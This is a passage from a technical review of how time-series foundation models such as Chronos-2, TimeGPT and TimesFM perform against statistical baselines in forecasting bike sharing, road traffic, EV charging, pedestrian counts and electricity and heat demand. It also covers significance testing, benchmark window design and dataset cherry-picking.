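A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally accurate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with five tests, a p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its position. That result and all those before it count as significant.

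If the p-values at five horizons are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.20, only the first is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant under that method. Bonferroni suits a city that will switch its forecasting system based on one result, because it limits the chance of making any false claim. For a survey of where a model does well, Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable because it limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. Ebrahim and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg for their simulations, with 108 tests for each classical method (36 scenarios at three ranges of horizons).

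If the tests treat hourly errors as independent, their p-values will be too small, and neither correction will fix that. Counts of wins can mislead for the same reason. If a model is better at 250 of 342 stations but the stations share the same ten days, a single spell of good weather could produce most of the 250 wins. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* handles such counts correctly. Its neighbouring 400-day windows share 399 days, so it reports the percentage of positive windows only as a description and doesn't test it for significance.

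An operator can avoid most corrections for multiple comparisons by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the day-ahead error of the chosen foundation model against the current method, and treating everything else as exploratory. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes some tests that compare several methods or horizons jointly.

### How fev-bench chooses windows and tests differences

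Shchur and colleagues base the number of test windows on the number of series. A dataset with fewer than 10 series gets up to 20 windows, one with 10 to 2,000 gets up to 10, and a larger one gets a single window. The first window must also have at least $2H+1$ values before it, where $H$ is the horizon in steps. Under this rule, a month of hourly taxi data from Shenzhen has room for only two week-long windows.

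For city and energy data, the resulting tests vary greatly in length:

| Task | Series | Windows | Length of each window | Days tested, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen taxis, every 15 minutes | 156 | 10 | 1 day | 10 |
| Shenzhen taxis, hourly | 156 | 2 | 7 days | 14 |
| Seattle road traffic, every 5 minutes | 323 | 10 | 1 day | 10 |
| Seattle road traffic, hourly | 323 | 10 | 7 days | 70 |
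| European electricity load, every 15 minutes | 6 | 20 | 1 day | 20 |
| European electricity load, hourly | 6 | 20 | 7 days | 140 |

The rule saves computing time and works well when the series are largely unrelated. Sensors in one city are related, so extra series are a poor substitute for the days the rule removes. The quarter-hourly European test uses at most 20 days from about five years of data.

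Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap over tasks to judge whether one model is really better than another. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the first model's win rate and average error reduction. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results. If the interval for the win rate lies entirely above 50%, the lead does not depend on a few tasks. By this standard, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of all the other models, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate. Shchur and colleagues prefer these intervals to the Nemenyi test, a common alternative based on average ranks, because that test often misses real differences and doesn't show their size.

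Their bootstrap measures how much the overall result would change with a different mix of tasks. Each task enters as one fixed error per model, whether that error comes from 10 test days or 140, so the bootstrap does not capture how much a single task's result would change with different test days. The interval for the whole benchmark can therefore be narrow even when the result for one task, such as taxis in Shenzhen, is very uncertain.

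The bootstrap also treats the tasks as independent, but some are correlated. Shchur and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for creating correlated tasks by testing the same data at several horizons. They avoid that but include several datasets at more than one frequency. The seven mobility tasks come from three collections. Seattle road traffic appears three times, and Shenzhen taxis and a traffic dataset called M-DENSE appear twice each. If a model won all seven tasks, a simple sign test that treated them as independent would give a p-value of 0.016. If the test counted them as three sources, the p-value would be 0.25. The bootstrap would not help with so few tasks, because a model that wins every task also wins every redraw, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

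### Choosing the datasets

Even careful tests can mislead if the researcher chooses which datasets to report. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They ran 13 methods, including seasonal naive, ARIMA and six deep learning models, on 13 benchmark datasets, then searched for small groups of datasets that favoured each method. By choosing four datasets, a typical number in published studies, they could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three.

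| Datasets reported | Methods that could look best | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With six datasets, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Two deep learning models had very uneven results, yet Informer could look best on groups of up to five datasets and TCN on groups of up to six. Exponential smoothing was more consistent than most methods. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

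These percentages show what a determined researcher could do, not how often anyone does it. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and the search used whichever suited each method. Roque and colleagues also did not test any foundation models. But a team can let the results influence its choice of datasets without meaning to, for example by dropping one because "the results looked odd".

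Researchers can also pick the test period that makes their model look best. A year contains 36 separate ten-day periods. If a model were exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the standard error for ten days were 3.2%, the best of those periods would typically show a gain of almost 7%. Readers of the published table could not tell that the period had been picked from 36.

The best protection is to fix the plan before seeing any results. Ebrahim and colleagues wrote down their processes, methods, error measures and tests on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts, and recorded every later departure, including dropping the Diebold–Mariano test. An operator's plan can fit on one page. It should list the dates, forecast origins, baselines, error measure and main comparison, and state the smallest gain that would justify switching. If daily gains are independent and have a standard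 deviation of 10%, an average gain of little more than 1% over a full year is statistically significant, but it may not pay for a new forecasting system.

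## Results for bike sharing, road traffic and vehicle charging

Foundation models have the lowest error in most published tests on city mobility data. But most of these tests are short and omit at least one of the usual baselines. The models' lead over a good simple method is also often only about half their lead over a poor one.

### TimeGPT on bikes in New York and Vienna

Graser compared TimeGPT with AutoARIMA, seasonal naive and historical average on two bike-sharing datasets. The New York data are hourly arrivals and departures in 128 grid cells from April to September 2014. The Vienna data are the numbers of bikes available at 120 stations from May to mid-August 2019. In both cities the test covered the last ten days. The table gives each method's RMSE and, in brackets, how far TimeGPT's error was below it:

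| City and horizon | TimeGPT | AutoARIMA | Seasonal naive | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1 hour | 5.70 | 7.18 (21%) | 8.93 (36%) | 10.78 (47%) |
| New York, 12 hours | 7.62 | 10.55 (28%) | 8.93 (15%) | 10.78 (29%) |
| New York, 24 hours | 8.93 | 10.42 (14%) | 8.93 (0%) | 10.78 (17%) |
| Vienna, 1 hour | 2.32 | 2.26 (−2%) | 7.87 (71%) | 7.04 (67%) |
| Vienna, 12 hours | 4.84 | 5.10 (5%) | 7.87 (39%) | 7.04 (31%) |
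| Vienna, 24 hours | 5.67 | 6.20 (9%) | 7.87 (28%) | 7.04 (19%) |

In New York, TimeGPT was well ahead at one hour but only level with seasonal naive at 24 hours. In Vienna, AutoARIMA was slightly ahead at one hour and TimeGPT slightly ahead after that. Ten days are too few to confirm the small gaps between TimeGPT and AutoARIMA in Vienna.

The simple baselines were weak versions. In *The quest for a fair TimeGPT benchmark*, a blog post on the Vienna test, Graser (2025) describes seasonal naive as repeating the previous day, and the historical average as nearly a straight line at the past mean. If the New York test, which covered 21 to 30 September 2014, used the same settings, seasonal naive was at a disadvantage on three of the ten days. These were two Mondays and a Saturday, for which the previous day is a poor guide.

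Even these weak forecasts would probably have beaten TimeGPT a day ahead in New York if Graser had averaged them. For two forecasts with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}$$

Here the gap between the two forecasts is yesterday's value minus the mean. That is the historical average's own error a day earlier, so its typical size is about 10.78. The RMSE of the averaged forecast is therefore about

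$$\sqrt{\frac{8.93^2+10.78^2}{2}-\frac{10.78^2}{4}} \approx 8.3$$

which is 7% below TimeGPT's. The same estimate for Vienna is 6.6, and there TimeGPT's error of 5.67 is 14% lower. TimeGPT's day-ahead result is therefore more impressive in Vienna than in New York.

AutoARIMA's errors in New York at 12 and 24 hours are close to those of the flat average, as would be expected from a model without a seasonal period. Graser used StatsForecast, which applies no seasonal period by default, and the paper does not say which period was set. If AutoARIMA did run without one, TimeGPT's leads of 28% and 14% reflect little more than the daily cycle in its forecasts. The omission would matter less in Vienna, where yesterday's value was a worse forecast than the flat average. TimeGPT's lead there was only 5% to 9%, and even that depended on how AutoARIMA was run. AutoARIMA's 24-hour error was 6.39 in the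 blog post but 6.20 in the paper, which reduced TimeGPT's lead from 11% to 9%.

Comparing a new model with an old baseline score can exaggerate its gain. A 2016 study of the New York data reported an error of 10.56 for ARIMA forecasts one hour ahead, hardly better than the flat average. Graser lists that score but also ran AutoARIMA, which had an error of 7.18. TimeGPT's error is 46% lower than the 2016 ARIMA score but 21% lower than the AutoARIMA score. Graser also lists a neural network called ASTIR with an error of 4.18, so TimeGPT was not the most accurate method on this dataset.

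The Vienna test uses the highest number of bikes available at the station in each hour, which is not the same as demand. A station with six bikes at 8:00 and none from 8:10 counts as having six, which hides the shortage that an operator wants to predict. The number of bikes also changes slowly from one hour to the next, so the last value would be a strong baseline one hour ahead. Graser's comparison doesn't include that baseline, and TimeGPT's 71% lead over yesterday's value doesn't show whether TimeGPT would beat it.

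TimeGPT's lead over AutoARIMA was larger in New York than in Vienna at all three horizons. The New York data have been public for years, so leakage could explain this, but the differences in the quantities forecast and a missing seasonal period could too. Both test periods fall in the warmer months, and the only error measure reported is RMSE, which gives the most weight to the busiest places.

Graser first ran the New York test with TimeGPT's built-in function for forecasting past periods, then found that the function ignored the requested horizon, a fault other testers could easily miss. The published results come from a separate backtest instead.

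### Chronos-2 on ten transport datasets

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues tested Chronos-2 on nine datasets of bike trips and road traffic and one of vehicle charging. Their summary compares it with the historical average and the best deep learning model. Their detailed results also include Rodrigues's corrected average, which adds a regression on recent residuals and is a much stronger baseline at short horizons. The gains below are reductions in mean absolute error at the longest horizon, or across all horizons where the paper gives only one figure:

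| Data | Horizon | Gain over historical average | Gain over corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike trips, New York, 2016 | up to 6 hours | 9% | 9% |
| Bike flows, New York, 2017 | 3 hours | 20% | 14% |
| Taxi speeds, Shenzhen | 1 hour | 47% | 30% |
| Road speeds, South Korea | 1 hour | 11% | 10% |
| Road speeds, California (PeMSD7) | 45 minutes | 26% | 16% |
| Road speeds, San Francisco Bay Area | 1 hour | 24% | 12% |
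| Traffic volumes, California (PeMSD4) | up to 1 hour | 28% | 6% |
| Road speeds, Los Angeles (METR-LA) | 1 hour | −13% | −17% |
| Road speeds, Seattle (RMSE) | 5 minutes | 62% | 5% |

Chronos-2 beat the corrected average on eight of the nine datasets, which is good evidence that it is useful at these horizons. Excluding Seattle, its median gain was 22% over the historical average but only 11% over the corrected average. The difference between the two gains is largest in Seattle, where the forecast is only five minutes ahead and the historical average ignores the latest speed reading.

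Chronos-2 beats the corrected average by 19% in RMSE on the 2016 bike trips and by 32% on the 2017 bike flows, and both leads are larger than in mean absolute error. Its point forecasts are medians, which usually do better on absolute errors, so the larger leads in RMSE suggest that it avoided some of the largest misses. However, it also received the other bike series as a covariate.

The forecasts extend at most one hour ahead for roads and six hours for bikes, so these results cannot show how Chronos-2 would do a day ahead. Even the "longer horizons" at which the paper reports the greatest advantage are short for planning. The tests of bikes and roads last between five days and a month. All the data predate Chronos-2's release by more than two years. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues call the datasets out-of-domain but describe no check for overlap with the model's training data.

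### Copied ARIMA scores and a missing seasonal naive

The paper includes ARIMA for six of the ten datasets, and asterisks mark five of those scores as copied from earlier publications. At the longest horizon reported, all five are worse than the historical average:

| Data | ARIMA (copied) | Historical average | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike flows, New York | 13.00 | 5.97 | 4.76 |
| Road speeds, South Korea | 4.04 | 3.18 | 2.83 |
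| Road speeds, San Francisco Bay Area | 3.38 | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Traffic volumes, California (PeMSD4) | 33.73 | 26.26 | 18.83 |
| Road speeds, Los Angeles | 6.90 | 4.19 | 4.72 |

On New York's bike flows, Chronos-2's error was 63% below ARIMA's but only 14% below that of the corrected historical average. That average is a fixed weekly pattern, and ARIMA's error was more than twice as large, so the ARIMA model almost certainly included no weekly pattern. In Los Angeles, Chronos-2 beat the copied ARIMA score but lost to the historical average.

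The sixth ARIMA score, for vehicle charging, is not marked as copied, but it looks no more reliable than the copied ones. ARIMA's mean absolute error in forecasting charging-station occupancy three hours ahead was 70% higher than the last-value forecast's. The last-value forecast is a special case of ARIMA, so a sound procedure for selecting the ARIMA model should rarely do that much worse.

The results do not include seasonal naive forecasts for any of the ten datasets. This hardly matters at horizons of an hour or less, because the corrected average is a better baseline. It matters more for vehicle charging, where horizons reach 12 hours and the last value is the only statistical baseline in the summary.

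### Los Angeles, and intervals that miss too often

Chronos-2 clearly failed only on the Los Angeles dataset. Its mean absolute error there was higher than the corrected average's by 1% at 15 minutes, 7% at 30 minutes and 17% at an hour. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that roads in Los Angeles interact in complex ways, and that a model with a map of the network has an advantage. DCRNN, a neural network that uses such a map, had an error of 3.60 at one hour, compared with 4.72 for Chronos-2.

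The one-week context could be another cause, since the historical average used about twelve weeks of training data. But neither explanation fits the Bay Area data, where Chronos-2 had the same context length. Its lead over the corrected average grew from 5% at 15 minutes to 12% at an hour, and it also beat DCRNN at an hour. An operator therefore can't tell from the type of data alone whether the model will work.

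Chronos-2's 80% intervals covered 77% to 80% of outcomes for nine of the twelve quantities tested (three of the twelve are from the charging data). Coverage was 71% in Los Angeles, 64% for the 2016 Citi Bike trips and 63% for taxi speeds in Shenzhen. The number of Citi Bike trips therefore fell outside the interval in 36% of cases instead of 20%, so an operator who used these intervals to size a reserve of bikes would have had the wrong number much more often than planned.

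Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues link the low coverage to frequent zeros. However, when demand comes in whole numbers, a correct interval usually covers more than 80% of outcomes. Chronos-2's quantiles are not whole numbers, which may be one cause of the low coverage. If the lower end of an interval is 0.1 trips, a count of zero is a miss, even though the forecast was practically right. Rounding the lower end down and the upper end up would fix such cases. How much this would help depends on how many of the misses were zeros, which the paper doesn't report.

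### Charging errors that do not grow with the horizon

The largest gains in the paper are for vehicle charging in Shenzhen. Compared with the last-value forecast, Chronos-2 reduced the mean absolute error by 71% for station occupancy, 82% for session duration and 77% for charging volume. Yet its errors are almost identical at every horizon. These are the RMSEs for occupancy, in hundredths:

| Method | 3 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
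|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 8.32 | 10.60 | 12.38 | 13.06 |
| ARIMA | 10.32 | 10.94 | 11.48 | 11.67 |
| TimeXer (best deep learning model) | 7.26 | 8.16 | 8.64 | 8.10 |
| Chronos-2 | 4.57 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.57 |

Chronos-2's errors for duration and volume vary just as little with the forecast horizon. Its intervals for occupancy are practically the same width at three hours as at twelve, and they cover 78% of outcomes at both horizons.

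Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues treat stable errors as a strength of Chronos-2, which avoids the build-up of errors in methods that forecast one step at a time. Chronos-2 predicts the whole horizon at once, which can slow the growth of errors. But a forecast made three hours ahead can use nine more hours of data than one made twelve hours ahead for the same time. The two should be equally accurate only if the extra data contain nothing useful for the forecast.

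On the Shenzhen taxi speeds, Chronos-2's error rose by 0.4% between the 15-minute and one-hour forecasts, but the corrected average's error rose by only 2.6%, so recent values evidently added little. If charging followed an almost fixed weekly pattern, errors would be flat for the same reason, and a weekly historical average would be about as accurate as Chronos-2. The paper reports neither that average nor a weekly seasonal naive forecast for the charging data, so readers cannot check this.

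The evaluation itself could also produce flat errors. Overlapping test windows in one batch could leak later values into earlier forecasts, or the program could score hours closer to the forecast origin than the labels indicate. The size of the errors is consistent with the second possibility. The last-value forecast's mean absolute error is 4.04 at three hours and 5.97 at six. It grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so it would be about 2.3 at one hour. Chronos-2's error of 1.90 at every horizon is about what a good one-hour forecast might achieve. This extrapolation is rough, however, and a regular weekly pattern or leaked values could produce the same error.

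The published description does not settle the question, and flat errors alone do not prove a fault. To settle it, someone could rerun the experiment, forecasting each station separately, saving the forecasts with their target times and adding the two weekly baselines. Until then, the charging results are too uncertain to support a claim about demand several hours ahead.

Other recent studies of charging demand do not fill the gap. *Electric Vehicle Charging Load Forecasting* (2025) compares ARIMA with a boosted-tree method and three neural networks for stations, regions and cities, but none of them is a pretrained foundation model. *On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026) fits ARIMA automatically to each charger and reports that it had the second-highest error (MASE) of all methods. Because a single charger is often idle and its sessions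 start at irregular times, beating ARIMA at one charger is weaker evidence than beating it on the total for a district.

### Taxi, traffic and transit studies with weaker baselines

Luca, Beneduce and Lepri (2025), in *TS-Mob*, also report large gains over ARIMA in forecasting the number of trips between pairs of places one step ahead. Zero-shot TimesFM's mean absolute error was 33% lower than ARIMA's for New York bikes, 60% lower for Beijing taxis and 66% lower for travel between districts in Spain. The only other classical methods were a moving average and a version of ARIMA for several series. Without seasonal naive or a historical average by hour in the comparison, readers can't tell whether the ARIMA was any good.

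The New York data cover the same six months of 2014 as Graser's. On Graser's data, a newer ARIMA more than halved TimeGPT's apparent gain. The Beijing taxi data cover one week, according to Luca and colleagues, which is too short for any fitted method to learn a weekly cycle. Their results still suggest that fine-tuning matters less than the choice of baseline, since it lowered TimesFM's error on New York bikes by only 2%, from 3.04 to 2.98.

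Kotian and Liao (2025), in *Zero-shot learning for predicting transportation traffic volume*, used test periods too short to provide strong evidence. They compared TimeGPT and a small Chronos model with exponential smoothing and seasonal naive, using daily traffic through a Swiss tunnel and hourly traffic at four road junctions. They tested on the last 2% of each dataset, which is 15 days for the tunnel. If they split the junction data by year, as their results suggest, the test for 2015 covers about 29 hours at the end of December. They also describe seasonal naive as repeating the most recent value, which would make it a last-value forecast.

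The two foundation models did better than the statistical methods on the tunnel data. For the junctions, Kotian and Liao report in one place that the foundation models had a lower average error than the statistical methods, and in another that the foundation models' average error was higher in 2016 and 2017. Their general conclusion that zero-shot models "excel in predicting traffic volume" is stronger than these results support.

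Larger benchmarks can also lack classical baselines. In *UrbanFM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on traffic, bike and other mobility data from over 100 cities and compared it with other foundation models and neural networks on 12 datasets. UrbanFM had the lowest average percentage error. In the longer forecasts for road sensors, its zero-shot error was 17.0%, against 19.9% and 20.5% for two networks trained on the data being forecast. The forecasting comparison did not include ARIMA, seasonal naive or historical average forecasts. The researchers used classical methods only in a separate test on filling in missing data.

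The models in that benchmark also received only 12 past values for the shorter forecasts and 24 for the longer ones. With five-minute data, this is one or two hours, so a general model such as Chronos would have no daily cycle to work from. UrbanFM learned city patterns during training and depends less on recent history. Its lead may be real when the history is this short, but an operator with months of data would not normally give Chronos only two hours.

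Foundation models' forecasts can also be consistently too high or too low at particular places. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) uses TimesFM to estimate what transit ridership in New York would have been without the city's congestion charge. According to the paper, the model's raw forecasts may be biased for some routes and stations, and its intervals may not fit local ridership. An operator can estimate such a bias from past forecast errors and subtract it. A fair test would then apply the same correction to the baselines.

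### A full year of pedestrian counts

A study of pedestrians in Melbourne has a much better test period. Hari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?*, tested TimesFM and Chronos-2 on hourly counts for the whole of 2017, with weekly seasonal naive as the simple baseline. They ran each model with one week of context and with a long context of 16,000 hours for TimesFM and 8,192 for Chronos-2. The table shows how far the models' mean absolute errors were below seasonal naive's at the three sensors in the published results:

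| Sensor and horizon | TimesFM, one week | TimesFM, long | Chronos-2, one week | Chronos-2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, 1 day | 2% | 29% | 17% | 27% |
| Busy, 1 week | 0% | 24% | 7% | 18% |
| Medium, 1 day | −24% | 37% | 31% | 40% |
| Medium, 1 week | −18% | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| Quiet, 1 day | 12% | 29% | 28% | 34% |
| Quiet, 1 week | 6% | 23% | 16% | 24% |

With a long context, both models beat a forecast that repeated last week's values everywhere, and they were still 19% to 25% better a month ahead. With only one week of context, TimesFM was no better than seasonal naive at the busy sensor and clearly worse at the medium one. The short context also made the forecast peaks too low. In Melbourne, the longer context lowered Chronos-2's day-ahead error by 8% to 13%. These results support the suspicion that Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues's one-week context made Chronos-2 less accurate.

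Averaging alone could explain part of the models' lead over seasonal naive. If counts at a given hour varied randomly from week to week around a stable level, a four-week average would have about 21% less error than seasonal naive, and an average over a very long history would have 29% less. A good historical average could therefore match the week-ahead gains of 18% to 28%. The day-ahead gains, which reach 40%, are harder to explain this way. Hari and colleagues did not run a historical average or ARIMA, and they do not report checking whether either model had trained on Melbourne's public pedestrian counts.

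Methods trained on local data were sometimes nearly as accurate as the foundation models. At the busy sensor, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, had a day-ahead error of 148.9 pedestrians an hour, compared with 143.4 for TimesFM and 146.2 for Chronos-2. LightGBM was trained on six years of data but used only the previous week's counts as inputs.

Kreusel and colleagues provide the missing comparison with a historical average, but report it only as a mean across their nine datasets. Their test also covers a full year of day-ahead forecasts. Weekly seasonal naive had a MASE of 1.036 and the historical average 1.105. Without calendar inputs, TimesFM-3 was 37% better than seasonal naive and Chronos-2 was 33% better. As far as the researchers know, none of the data were in the models' training sets.

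This is stronger evidence for a day-ahead advantage than any of the bike tests, though the average combines transport and energy results. The historical average probably did worse than last week's values because it used up to 341 days of history, so in winter it still included the previous summer. A rolling four-week average might have narrowed the gap.

Hari and colleagues also tested the models during SAIL, a five-day festival in Amsterdam in August 2025. The foundation models did far worse than seasonal naive when forecasting a day ahead. For the fourth day at the busiest sensor, repeating the previous day gave a mean error of 42 people per three-minute count, against 153 for TimesFM and 175 for Chronos-2. But in these runs the foundation models had only six hours of context, while seasonal naive used the whole previous day, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform with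 all the available data.

Two hours ahead, the better method depended on whether the day resembled the one before:

| Day of the festival | Seasonal naive | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (after the opening day) | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 42.5 | 56.7 |
| 5 (closing day) | 85.2 | 49.7 |

The opening and closing days had different crowd patterns from the days between them. Copying therefore worked on days 3 and 4 but failed on days 2 and 5, when Chronos-2 benefited from the latest counts. None of the seven methods in the study predicted the crowd that fireworks drew on the evening of 23 August. The organisers had scheduled the fireworks in advance, but none of the methods received the festival programme as an input.

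## Results for electricity and heat demand

Tests on electricity and heat tend to last longer than those on bikes and traffic, and four of the six main studies include a full year. In every study with a simple baseline, Chronos-2's typical error was lower than the baseline's. But only one of the six fitted an ARIMA model, and in several the foundation model received weather data that no operator would have had in advance. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tested four foundation models on regional electricity demand without any simple baseline.

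| Study | Place and level | Horizon | Test length | Seasonal naive or fitted statistical model? | Future weather supplied | Best zero-shot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* | Heat: Munich district, city of Flensburg | 1 day | 1 year | Yes: 24-hour seasonal naive, AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing | Observed temperature | Chronos-2: RMSE 12.5% and 9.8% of mean demand |
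| ChandraMohan | Electricity: eight series, from a household to a state | 1 and 7 days | Four six-week periods | Yes: daily and weekly seasonal naive | None | Chronos-2: median MAE 39% and 19% below weekly seasonal naive |
| *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* | Electricity: German region, 200 feeders, 287 Portuguese clients | Up to 4 days | 2 years, 1 year, 5 months | Yes: last day of the same type | Observation-based data or very short-range forecasts | Chronos-2: MAE 2.9%, 19.4% and 7.9% of mean demand |
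| Kaas and colleagues | Electricity: the same 200 feeders | Up to 4 days | 1 year | No, but a four-week average | Forecasts issued 1–3 hours ahead | Chronos-2: median MAE 3.84 kW |
| Kaljevic and colleagues | Electricity: New England, California, one utility | 1 day | 1 year each | No | None, exact or with artificial noise | Chronos-2: MAPE 2.7–3.4% without future inputs |
| *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* | Electricity: Texas load zones | 1 day | 6 months | No | None | TimesFM: MAE 7.8% of peak demand |

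The errors in the last column use different measures, so they can't be compared between rows.

### District heating in Munich and Flensburg

The heating study is the only one of the six that compares foundation models with both seasonal naive and ARIMA. It covers a Munich district of 11 buildings and the city-wide network of Flensburg, with one 24-hour forecast a day throughout 2024. These are the RMSEs as a share of mean demand:

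| Method | Munich | Flensburg |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (best trained network) | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Exponential smoothing | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| AutoARIMA | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| Seasonal naive (24 hours) | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| Last value | 23.7% | 22.4% |

Chronos-2's error was 45% lower than seasonal naive's in Munich and 37% lower in Flensburg. Compared with AutoARIMA's, it was 39% and 38% lower. Chronos-2's 95% intervals, computed by resampling whole weeks, don't overlap with either baseline's, so chance is an unlikely explanation. TabPFN-TS had a similar lead, which memorised data can't explain because its underlying model was trained only on artificial tables.

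The 24-hour season is reasonable for Munich, where heat demand has no strong weekly cycle. The statistical models seem poorly fitted, since in Flensburg AutoARIMA did no better than seasonal naive and exponential smoothing did 37% worse. Neither model used temperature, while both foundation models received the actual temperatures for the next 24 hours. Outdoor temperature drives much of the demand for heat, so the study lacks an important baseline, a regression with ARIMA errors that uses the same temperatures.

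The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained on the 2023 data, did receive those temperatures. Its error was 17% higher than Chronos-2's in Munich but only 9% higher in Flensburg, where a comparison of daily ranks found no clear difference between the two. Part of the gap in Munich may come from the network's older training data, because the district was still growing. In a longer test from 2021 to 2024, the researchers retrained eight methods whenever a statistical check detected a change in demand. This cut their average error by 4% in the first year and 18% in the fourth. Chronos-2's error was still lower than their average, but by about 4 percentage points instead of as much as 8.

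For week-ahead forecasts, the study compares only the two foundation models. TabPFN-TS was slightly better over three selected weeks, but Chronos-2 had the lower error over the full year, at 15.6% compared with 17.1%.

### Electricity forecasts from past data

ChandraMohan gave no weather data to either the Chronos models or the simple rules, so the results show how much the Chronos models improve on those rules using past demand alone. In week-ahead forecasts, Chronos-2's median gain was 18.7% over repeating last week's values and 15.3% over the simple rule that did best in validation. The older Chronos-Bolt had a median gain of 17.3% over last week's values, with 21 clear wins out of 30, and 11.9% over the rule that did best in validation, with 14 clear wins.

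Copying last week's values is sometimes almost impossible to beat. At one Portuguese meter, 99.4% of the hourly values in 2014 were identical to those a week earlier. ChandraMohan also trained two machine-learning methods on each series. On the other series, these methods usually did worse than the best simple rule, so Chronos-2's wins over them are weak evidence that it would beat a well-built local model.

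Kaljevic and colleagues compared four foundation models with four trained networks on regional demand. In this part of their study, no method received future weather. The table shows the mean absolute percentage errors of the foundation models and of TimesNet, the best trained network:

| Method | New England | North American utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
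| Moirai 2.0 | 3.52% | 3.06% | 2.85% |
| TimesNet | 4.02% | 3.14% | 3.08% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.91% | 3.38% | 3.27% |
| TiRex | 4.03% | 3.73% | 3.27% |

Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 beat all the trained networks on every dataset. TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex were about level with TimesNet, a trained network, in New England and behind it elsewhere. Fine-tuning lowered Chronos-2's errors by about another 6%.

The comparison favours the foundation models in one respect. Kaljevic and colleagues tried several context lengths for each of them and kept the one with the lowest error, but gave every trained network one week of context. They do not say whether they chose these lengths using validation data. Chronos-2 also received past weather, which the other three foundation models could not use.

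### Why the Texas errors were so high

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It describes zero-shot errors of 7.7% to over 14% across electricity demand, solar and wind power as far too high for practical grid operation. For electricity demand alone, the errors ranged from 7.8% for TimesFM to 12.3% for Tiny Time Mixer, a very small model from IBM.

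These errors are shares of peak demand, so they would be higher as shares of average demand. TimesFM 2.5's errors in the study by Kaljevic and colleagues were only 3.3% to 3.9% of actual demand. The Texas study used an older version of TimesFM, but the short context is a more likely reason for most of the gap. The researchers used five-minute data and supplied at most two days of it, twice the forecast horizon. TimesFM accepted only 512 values, or 43 hours, and Tiny Time Mixer only 256, or 21 hours. A forecast for Monday made on Sunday night was therefore based almost entirely on weekend data. With hourly averages, 512 values would have covered three weeks.

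The verdict is fair for the models as the researchers ran them. But the comparison didn't include a seasonal naive forecast or an ARIMA, so it doesn't show that an operator would do better with either.

Fine-tuning on data from 2017 reduced TimesFM's error from 7.8% to 2.8%. The best conventional network, trained on the same data, had an error of 3.6%, and the best transformer (a neural network built on attention) trained from scratch had 3.1%. TimesFM's advantage was largest at short horizons. One hour ahead, its error was 21% below that of the best transformer trained from scratch, but a day ahead it was only 9% below.

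### What weather inputs add

Methods that use only past demand can't predict a change in the weather. Suppose each degree of cooling raises heat demand by 4%, and tomorrow will be five degrees colder than today. Demand will rise by 20%, so a forecast that copies today's demand will be about 17% too low. A more sophisticated model without a weather forecast will make much the same error. A method that uses tomorrow's temperature can remove most of it.

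Electricity demand also depends on sunshine where there are rooftop solar panels, as in Victoria. A forecast that averages the past four weeks reflects average sunshine, so it is wrong on both bright and dull days.

Kaas and colleagues measured the value of this information on 200 low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply a few dozen homes and businesses each. Their quarter-hourly forecasts covered the next four days. The table gives the median across feeders of each method's mean absolute error:

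| Method | Weather and calendar inputs | Error | Below the four-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week average for the same weekday | No | 5.32 kW | – |
| TabPFN-TS | No | 5.00 kW | 6% |
| Chronos-2 | No | 4.81 kW | 9% |
| XGBoost with recent demand | Yes | 4.18 kW | 21% |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 4.14 kW | 22% |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 3.84 kW | 28% |

About two thirds of Chronos-2's gain came from the extra inputs. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, beat Chronos-2 when only XGBoost had those inputs. When both models had the same inputs, Chronos-2's error was 8% lower than XGBoost's.

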